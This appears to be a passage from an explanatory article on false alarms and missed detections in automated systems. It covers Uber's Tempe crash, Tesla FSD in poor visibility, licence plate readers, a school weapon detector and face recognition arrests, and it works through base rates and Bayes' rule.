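Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. When the label changed from "other" to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. At 3.9 seconds the label was still "vehicle", so the software had a short history to use and predicted movement. It lost that history when the label changed again, and the same thing happened when the label became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

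Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. If she had moved 1.5 metres sideways in one second, then at that speed she would move almost 6 metres in the next 3.9 seconds, which is more than the width of a typical lane. With only one position, the software could not calculate her speed.

The software had another fault besides losing the history. Even when the label stayed the same, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

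NTSB investigators also wrote that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The final report specifies that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their movement to predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled this woman as one.

These errors were mostly misclassifications and bad predictions rather than misses or hallucinations. The sensors tracked a real object until the crash, but the software didn't recognise it as a danger until 1.2 seconds before impact.

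The delay made the necessary braking much harder. When the car was 3.9 seconds from impact, it was 243 feet (74 metres) away, and a steady deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. At 2.6 seconds, when the software first used the label "bicycle", it would have needed about 4.1. At 1.2 seconds it needed about 8.4, which was beyond the software's limit of 7. (These are rough calculations from the speeds and distances that NTSB published, and they leave out the time the brakes need to take effect.)

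### One second without braking

When the software finally detected the emergency, it was designed to wait one second before braking, a delay Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

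After that second, the software still calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent the crash. In such cases its rules did not allow maximum braking just to reduce the speed of impact. The software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Another limit would have weakened the braking even without the one-second delay. The software could increase its deceleration by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds. Uber later raised this limit to 20 and removed the delay. With both changes, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to about 23 mph, by a similar rough calculation.

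In terms of the earlier formula, Uber put a heavy penalty on false stops and relied on the operator to prevent the harm from misses. That could work only if the operator was watching the road. In-car video showed that she had been looking down towards her phone for an extended period, and she looked up about a second before impact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Further factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while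 impaired and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

The software's faults in labelling and tracking the pedestrian are well established, because they appear in the car's recorded data. But the NTSB did not name them as the official cause of the crash. It treated them as known limitations of an experimental system that Uber should have managed better.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In a simulation with sensor data from the crash, a version from September 2018 correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a crash it had already studied. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much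 the tracking fix contributed.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms. At the time, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. A car has much more time to check a suspected obstacle at that speed than at 45 mph.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. Low sun, fog or dust can hide a vehicle from a camera, so Tesla added software that is supposed to recognise when visibility is too poor and warn the driver. The regulator calls this a degradation detection system. It works similarly to the filters that mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", but assesses the whole view.

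In October 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility, starting with four reports. In March 2026 it moved the case to a more detailed stage, engineering analysis EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

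In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are preliminary findings, not a ruling that the cars have a defect.

A late alert is of little use. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres every second. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 133 metres. An alert for a stationary obstacle therefore has to come at least 4.6 seconds before the car would reach it.

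The degradation detector's threshold involves the same trade-off as the braking threshold. If the detector reacts whenever the sun is low, drivers will receive many unnecessary warnings and may start to ignore them, but if it waits until the cameras can barely detect anything, the warnings will come too late. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, NHTSA asks for the system's thresholds and its counts of correct and false detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

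In the same letter, the regulator also asked Tesla to list any changes since April 2023 that reduced phantom braking in poor visibility, and to say whether they led to more missed detections. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false braking and increase misses, but the request alone isn't evidence that Tesla raised it.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

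### Tesla's position

Tesla has publicly claimed that a newer method, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In its letter, the regulator asks for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the feature. It also quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether such statements match what the system can do.

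Tesla argues that FSD reduces crashes overall. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with an estimated US average of about 699,000 miles. Manually driven Teslas with safety features such as emergency braking on went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. Compared with those cars, Teslas using FSD went 2.4 to 2.7 times as far between major collisions, rather than roughly seven times as far.

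Even the smaller advantage is an average, which could hide a serious weakness in poor visibility. If 2% of driving took place in glare, fog or dust, and the crash rate there were five times as high as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would rise by only 8%. The figures also measure the car and its supervising driver together, and drivers may choose not to use FSD on difficult roads.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in late 2026, with a new network for processing camera images. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports Tesla's claim that critical situations requiring the driver to intervene became 25 times less frequent because of this network. Tesla did not explain how it calculated the figure.

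The timeline accompanying Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists EA26002 without an outcome. The article also describes a crash on October 13, 2026, in which a Tesla entered a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence that the system missed the patrol car.

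### Whether more sensors would help

The case for adding radar is strongest when the camera image contains too little information. Radar sends out its own radio waves, so low sun does not interfere with it, and it works through much fog and dust. It also measures distance directly. Radar might have detected the vehicle ahead in the crashes where FSD never did, but no published test has shown this for any of them.

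Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, the agency described the document as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for related emails, tests and data. The document's contents are not public.

Some also claim that Tesla knew about the risk when it removed radar in 2021. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the website Electrek, says that engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. It also says that he later acknowledged in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no good enough radar was available. These allegations are second-hand, and none of the regulator's published documents confirms them.

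Radar is less useful for cancelling a false detection by the camera. Suppose the camera's evidence puts the probability of an obstacle at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the radar detects nothing. If the radar misses 10% of real obstacles and never reports one when the road is clear, the lack of a radar detection multiplies the odds by 0.1. The probability drops to 2.4%, still above a 1% braking threshold, so the car should brake anyway. If the radar misses only 1% of obstacles, the probability falls to 0.25% and the car can continue. This may partly explain why a Tesla with radar still slowed down for a projected pedestrian.

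The crash in Tempe shows that extra sensors can't make up for faults in how the software uses their measurements. Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and about ten cameras, and it detected the woman in plenty of time to stop.

In 2024 Waymo recalled 672 of its robotaxis, which carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix at low speed. The software had given the pole a low damage score, which is an estimate of how harmful it would be to hit an object. This amounts to setting C<sub>miss</sub> too low in the earlier formula, and a car can then hit a pole even if its software detects the pole with complete confidence.

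Radar can also cause false stops. In 2015 Honda recalled some Acura cars because their radar-based braking system could mistake metal fences or guardrails beside the road for obstacles. A camera might have helped, since a guardrail looks very different from a car.

A second sensor or braking system can create problems that neither has alone. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the two were likely to misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking system takes priority, so that the built-in braking could stay on.

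## False alarms and false matches in surveillance

Surveillance systems often look for something rare, such as one stolen car among thousands of others, while driving systems look for things that are common on roads, such as cars and pedestrians. Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate is the share of examined cases that a system is meant to flag. Suppose 1 car in 10,000 is stolen, and a camera system flags 99% of stolen cars and 1% of all other cars. If a million cars drive past, 100 are stolen and the system flags 99 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 other cars, or 9,999. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged cars are stolen, although the system classifies 99% of all cars correctly.

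Bayes' rule expresses this as a formula:

P(stolen | alert) = P(alert | stolen) × P(stolen) / [P(alert | stolen) × P(stolen) + P(alert | not stolen) × P(not stolen)]

The vertical bar means "given". With the numbers above, the chance that a car is stolen given an alert is (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 1%. People easily confuse this with the 99% chance of an alert given a stolen car.

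A confidence score calibrated on a test set in which half the cars were stolen would be far too high on the street, where a much smaller share of cars are stolen.

### Reading a licence plate

An automated licence plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text, and compares the text with a "hot list" of plates that police are looking for. Flock Safety, a large US supplier, says its cameras operate in more than 6,000 communities and process over 20 billion reads a month, according to the Davis Vanguard, a Californian news site. Flock also says they read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions.

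If a license plate reader gets 96% of characters right and its errors are independent, it will read about 75% of seven-character plates correctly (0.96<sup>7</sup>). Real errors probably cluster, because dirt or blur can make several characters hard to read at once. The share of plates read correctly could be as high as 96%, if every misread plate were wrong in all seven characters, or as low as 72%, if no plate had more than one wrong character.

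Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that Flock has claimed accuracy rates from 93% to 99%. Both figures could be true of the same camera, since one that reads 99% of characters correctly would read about 93% of seven-character plates correctly if the errors were independent.

Most misread plates do no harm because the wrong text matches nothing on the hot list. In an invented example, a town's cameras make 100,000 reads, 50 of them of listed plates, and one misread in 300 matches a listed plate. At 96% accuracy per character, the cameras misread about 24,800 of the unlisted plates, which produces about 83 false alerts. They read about 38 of the 50 listed plates correctly, so about 69% of the alerts are false, even though fewer than 1 read in 1,000 produces a false alert.

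The table shows how the result changes with the camera's accuracy and the number of listed plates that pass it.

| Characters read correctly | Listed plates among 100,000 reads | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 50 | 83 | 38 | 69% |
| 99% | 50 | 23 | 47 | 33% |
| 96% | 10 | 83 | 8 | 92% |
| 96% | 500 | 82 | 376 | 18% |

Raising the accuracy from 96% to 99% prevents almost three-quarters of the false alerts, but a third of the remaining alerts are false. Without any change to the camera, the share of alerts that are false ranges from 18% to 92%, depending on how many wanted cars drive past.

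A longer hot list also produces more false alerts. California's long-standing format of a digit, three letters and three digits allows about 176 million plates. If misreads were spread evenly over all of them, one in 300 would match a list of about 590,000 plates. Doubling the list would then double the false alerts, even if no more wanted cars passed the cameras.

### Roseville's alerts

Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles that Flock's cameras sent in 2023 and 2024, and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and the other 416 were correct matches. The share of misreads is close to the 69% in the invented example, but it doesn't confirm the example's assumptions, because many other combinations of accuracy, traffic and list length would give the same share.

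The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates that the cameras read. A correct reading of an ordinary plate never becomes an alert, and neither does a misread that matches nothing, so the count leaves out nearly all reads. Jalopnik mistook the 71% for an error rate across all reads when its headline said the cameras were only getting plates right 29% of the time. In the example, the cameras misread 25% of all plates, but misreads caused 69% of the alerts.

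Roseville's police also say that the figure applies only to automated alerts, not to officers' searches for a particular car. Misread plates presumably affect those searches too, though the percentage doesn't apply to them. If a camera misreads a quarter of the plates it records, a search for a plate will miss about a quarter of the times the car passed.

Flock blames the way Roseville set up its cameras. The city had them photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock says the city also used older hardware and placed the cameras higher and farther from the cars than the company usually recommends. This setup could plausibly explain a high misread rate, since a distant plate covers fewer pixels. But the base-rate problem would produce many false alerts even with better cameras.

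Flock says performance in Roseville has improved significantly since 2024. The police have not confirmed this, because their data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. A supervisor reported that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in one week of April 2025 were wrong. That is more than the average of about 10 misreads a week in the earlier two years, which had 1,011 in total, though a single week proves little about the long-term rate.

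The errors in Roseville were also correlated. Flock's cameras flagged one man's car at least six times because they read a 9 on his plate as an 8. The false alerts continued after he removed a plate cover that officials thought might be to blame. An innocent driver whose plate differs from a listed plate by one easily confused character can therefore trigger repeated alerts, while most drivers never trigger any.

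The cameras also missed wanted cars, including some that police were looking for after mailbox burglaries and a deli break-in, so the 416 correct alerts don't show what share of wanted cars the system found.

### The stop in Toledo

On April 11, 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge pickup because a Flock camera had misread a 7 on his plate as a 2, which produced a match with a stolen vehicle. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*, officers ordered him out at gunpoint and released a police dog on him. He needed hospital treatment and then spent several hours in a jail cell.

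The stolen vehicle was a tan Chevrolet Malibu, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025), so a glance at the pickup should have raised doubts. Upchurch's lawsuit alleges that the officer read the pickup's real plate number to a dispatcher, received information confirming that it was not stolen, and continued because he found Upchurch's behaviour suspicious. Police charged Upchurch with obstruction and resisting arrest, and three months later the officer added a charge of failing to comply with an order. All three charges were dismissed in August 2024.

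The police department's investigation supports part of this account. According to WTOL's *Toledo police say investigation into K-9 use during traffic stop*, the department reprimanded the officer for failing to check the plate by eye against the alert, but found that his use of the dog was within policy. The camera caused the alert by misreading the plate, but a few seconds of checking would have shown that the alert was wrong.

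Flock's cameras already record each car's make and colour, and comparing these with the listed vehicle's would remove most false alerts of this kind. If only 1 innocent car in 50 happened to match on both, the check would reduce the 83 false alerts in the earlier example to about 2. It would keep all 38 true alerts, as long as the descriptions were correct and nobody had moved the plate to another car.

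A car's make and colour are much weaker evidence without a plate, because many people drive cars that match. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* mentions a woman with a black Dodge Durango who spent 13 days in jail after police searched Flock's system for one involved in a fatal hit-and-run.

### Correct readings of wrong records

Some false alerts occur when the camera reads the plate correctly but the hot list is wrong. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examines how the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used its plate readers in August and September 2025. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but later investigation showed that the car was not stolen. Over the same period, 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen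 car.

Of these 498 alerts, 161 (32%) were therefore false, and all 161 would have occurred even if the cameras had read every plate correctly. The 32% is only a rough guide to alerts in general, because officers took no recorded action on 4,575 of the 5,911 different plates that were flagged, and the software also records "no action taken" when an officer enters nothing. Dividing the 161 by the 210.6 million reads in those two months would not give a valid rate of false alerts per read, because the reads come from all of the department's cameras but the outcomes come only from the Axon cameras inside police cars.

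404 Media says the LAPD pulled over innocent people in all 161 cases. The inspector general's figure is the number of alerts found to be wrong after investigation, and some of them may not have led to a stop. The LAPD says such errors generally occur because another police force or the car's owner is late in reporting that the car has been found.

A hot list entry can also be incomplete. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a car journalist whom police stopped in Minnesota in a Jaguar Land Rover test car. The hot list, based on an LAPD report, had the plate as "34 DTM", but his plate was "34 10 DTM". Flock's camera read his plate correctly, but the matching software accepted the shorter entry as a match. An officer told him that police were tracking four other cars in Minnesota that week with plates of the same pattern.

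The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group, includes what appears to be the same stop in its running list of plate-reader errors and attributes it to a misread. The cause matters because training the camera on more pictures of plates would not have prevented this stop, but stricter matching rules or a complete hot list entry would have.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a weapon-detection system called Omnilert flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as possibly carrying a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of Doritos. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him.

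A statement from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert |
| 7:23 | Police arrive |

The detector made the first error. An Omnilert spokesperson mentioned the lighting as one reason. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education later found that the perceived threat was the movement of Allen's hand, not the bag. Mistaking the bag for a gun would be a misclassification, while reporting a gun because of how he moved his hand would be closer to a hallucination, as when a detector reports a saddle because the rest of the bicycle is there. A lack of training pictures of people holding harmless things in similar poses could explain either error.

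People had caught this error and cancelled the alert within two minutes. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the state report found that the principal missed the cancellation and contacted police. Officers who looked at the alert image afterwards thought the object looked more like a bag, WMAR-2 News reported in its coverage of the police response. A better detector might not have sent the alert, but a procedure that made the cancellation impossible to miss would also have kept the police away.

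Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said that the system had responded as designed. The school system's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". This is a fair defence of the detector if its job is to send doubtful images to people for review, but it does little to defend the whole process, which ended with police pointing guns at a boy who was eating crisps.

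The inspector general also found that the system had not shown bias against Allen, who is Black. An investigation of one incident cannot show whether the software falsely flags Black students more often than others. That would require counting false alarms for each group over many alerts.

Guns are so rare at school that false alarms are hard to avoid. Omnilert searches images from 7,000 school cameras in the county, according to an earlier article in The Baltimore Banner. Suppose it checks one image a second from each camera for ten hours a day, which comes to 252 million images. If it wrongly reports a gun in only 1 image in 100 million, it produces about 2.5 false alarms a day, or 450 in a school year of 180 days. If the cameras also record a real gun five times that year and the software detects it every time, about 1% of its alerts are right. (Apart from the number of cameras, these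 figures are invented.)

Such a system could still be worth having, because the harm from missing a gunman is enormous. By the same reasoning as for a car's brakes, a 1% chance of a gun justifies asking someone to look at a picture, which takes little effort. Sending armed officers does much more harm when the alert is wrong, so it should require a much higher probability, and someone should first check the image and confirm the alert.

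Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, researchers at the University of Virginia, argue in Salon that officials overlook this distinction in practice. They say that once a system signals a threat, officials focus on how to respond and no longer ask how certain the detection is. Lungu and Johnson also point out that vendors or police agencies often choose the threshold without public debate, although it affects how many people the police confront.

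### Searching for a face

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers. The network learns to give similar lists to photographs of the same person and different lists to photographs of different people. A similarity score then measures how close two lists are. One common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>b<sub>n</sub>) / (length of a × length of b)

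Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The chance that two photographs show the same person depends on both the score and how many other people the software has compared, so a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance.

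The software reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. When a phone checks whether a face belongs to its owner, it makes only one comparison, so a false match rate of one in a million gives a stranger a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking the phone.

A police search compares one photograph with a whole gallery of faces. The expected number of false matches is

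expected false matches = number of people in the gallery × false match rate

With the same software, a police search of a gallery of a million strangers would return one false match on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 63%.

A larger gallery is more likely to include the person police are looking for, but it also contains more people who resemble that person. The next table shows both effects with invented figures, based on a false match rate of 1 in a million and software that finds the right person 95% of the time if that person is in the gallery.

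| People in the gallery | Chance that the right person is included | Correct matches per search | False matches per search | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.095 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.475 | 1 | 32% |
| 100 million | 90% | 0.855 | 100 | 0.8% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. Each search can produce at most one correct match, but the number of false matches grows with the gallery. Engineers can raise the threshold for large galleries, but the software will then miss more of the people it should find, especially in blurred or badly lit pictures.

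Police can also have the software list the closest faces regardless of their scores. Such a search always returns a best match, even if the right person isn't in the gallery, just as a classifier with no "none of these" option always outputs one of its classes.

### Differences between groups

A single threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups. This happens if the network gives more similar lists of numbers to strangers in one group than to strangers in another. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in a million for one group and 1 in 50,000 for another. A search through a million people from the suspect's own group would then produce, on average, one false match for the first group and 20 for the second. If the second group makes up a small part of the test, the average rate could still be very low.

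Such a gap could have several causes. The network may have had too few training pictures of the second group to learn which features tell its members apart. The cameras may also record their faces in less detail, for example because of poor exposure. Researchers could test these causes separately by retraining the same network on different pictures or by photographing the same people under better lighting.

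The threshold determines how much of the overlap between the scores of strangers and true matches turns into false matches, but it doesn't cause the overlap. Raising the threshold for the second group could bring its false match rate down to 1 in a million, but police would then miss more of the true matches in that group. A better network or better pictures could reduce both errors.

False matches also depend on who is in the gallery. People of the same sex, age and ancestry tend to look more alike, so most false matches for a suspect probably come from the suspect's own group. If that group is overrepresented in a gallery of arrest photographs, its members will face more false matches even if the software's false match rate is the same for everyone.

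Published error rates for demographic groups often come from different tasks. Atlanta Black Star repeats a figure cited by the American Civil Liberties Union, that face recognition misidentified Black women 35% of the time in a 2018 study but rarely misidentified white men. The figure appears to come from a well-known test of software that classifies gender from photographs. The test showed a serious gap in accuracy, but 35% is not a false match rate because the software was not matching faces against a gallery.

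### The arrest of Angela Lipps

On July 14, 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee on charges of bank fraud in North Dakota. Vagle describes the case in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review's online edition. Lipps had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent 163 days in custody, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, before a judge dismissed the charges on December 24.

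Police had connected her to the fraud through a program that searches billions of photographs from the internet. At that scale, even very good software would return many false matches. With a false match rate of 1 in a million, a search through the faces of a billion different people would return about 1,000 strangers. A billion internet photographs would show fewer than a billion people, because many people appear more than once, but the number of strangers could still be large.

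Lungu and Johnson use her case as an example of the risk of a low threshold. That explanation is possible but unproven, because the police do not know exactly how the software arrived at its result. Without knowing the score, the threshold and the quality of the original picture, nobody can say whether the training data, the algorithm or the size of the collection was mainly responsible.

Police should have looked for independent evidence after the match. The software's maker said that its product was one tool in a broader investigation and that trained professionals had to find such corroboration. In the last row of the table above, a match had a 0.8% chance of being correct, or odds of about 1 to 117. By Bayes' rule, raising this to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would require other evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely if the person is guilty as if the person is innocent. Evidence that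 Lipps was in another state would have made the match much less likely to be correct.

The West Fargo police acknowledged "a few errors", including their reliance on AI tools used by a partner agency, and their chief said the department had changed its AI policies. It isn't clear how much checking anyone did between the search and the warrant. Vagle cites reports of other wrongful arrests after face recognition matches, including one in Orlando and one in New York, where the man arrested reportedly looked almost nothing like the suspect. These cases show that police sometimes fail to correct even an obvious mismatch, but they don't show how often this happens, because reporters rarely hear about the false matches that police reject.

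### What human checks can correct

A plate alert is fairly easy to check because people can read the correct number in the photograph and on the car. In Roseville, a dispatcher must compare the photograph with the listed plate, then ask the agency that listed it whether it still wants the car. This helps catch outdated records, which nobody can detect by looking at the plate. Before making a stop, officers must read the physical plate themselves and repeat the number to the dispatcher.

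The Roseville Police Department says that none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. If every misread had given officers a chance to stop the wrong car, this would suggest that the checks fail less than about 0.3% of the time. But many of the cars had probably gone by the time an officer could look for them, so fewer than 1,011 misreads would have tested the officers' own checks. The result is also self-reported.

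Toledo's rules also required officers to compare the plate with the alert, according to Upchurch's lawsuit, but such a rule works only if officers follow it. Roseville's staff may check more carefully because so many of their alerts are wrong. If nearly all alerts were right, people might stop looking closely, a problem called automation complacency that investigators warned about after Uber's crash in Tempe. A more accurate camera could then produce fewer false alerts, but a larger share of them could lead to wrongful stops.

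Checking a face match is much harder. The search picks the faces most similar to the suspect's out of millions, so even a false match is likely to look right to a detective or a witness. Asking someone whether the two photographs look alike mostly repeats the software's comparison. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as bank records, phone locations or an alibi, is much more useful.

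The benefit of human review also depends on how often reviewers accept false alerts and reject true ones. Suppose reviewers check the 83 false and 38 true plate alerts from the earlier example, and reject 90% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones. They pass about 8 false alerts and 37 true ones, which lowers the false share from 69% to 18%. A second, equally accurate reviewer who made independent mistakes would reduce the false alerts to about 1. But two reviewers looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake.

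The cases in Roseville, Toledo, Baltimore County and North Dakota don't provide these error rates. To measure them, researchers would have to test reviewers on a mix of true and false alerts under realistic time pressure. Better police records could also help. Los Angeles has no recorded outcomes for alerts from its roof-mounted cameras, and when several cars respond to the same alert, their officers can enter conflicting results. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General therefore recommended a standard way to document every stop that results from an alert.

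The harm a wrong alert can do depends on how officers respond to it. In Los Angeles, the alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the hot list, and officers often treat the stop as high-risk, which means calling for backup and ordering people out of the car. They used these tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrest. An innocent driver may face the same tactics if officers don't catch the error before the stop.

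### Rules on verification

US law leaves much of this checking to individual police departments. According to Jalopnik, six states require officers to verify a plate reader's information before a stop, but California does not. A 2015 California law requires police to publish a policy on how they use plate readers and protect the data. Los Angeles's policy says officers "shall attempt to verify" the record before an investigative stop, which is weaker than Roseville's rule that they must confirm the plate first.

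Upchurch's lawsuit claims that Toledo violated his rights under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures, by failing to train its officers properly. After the Roseville figures became public, California State Assembly member Josh Lowenthal called for a statewide study of how reliable plate readers are.

The inspector general's review recommended that Los Angeles stop deploying new plate readers until the public has had a say and the city has reassessed its vendors. 404 Media reports that the LAPD has since let its contract with Flock expire. This may address concerns about who can see the data, but it won't prevent more false alerts like the 161 in the review, which came from Axon's cameras reading plates correctly and comparing them with incorrect records.
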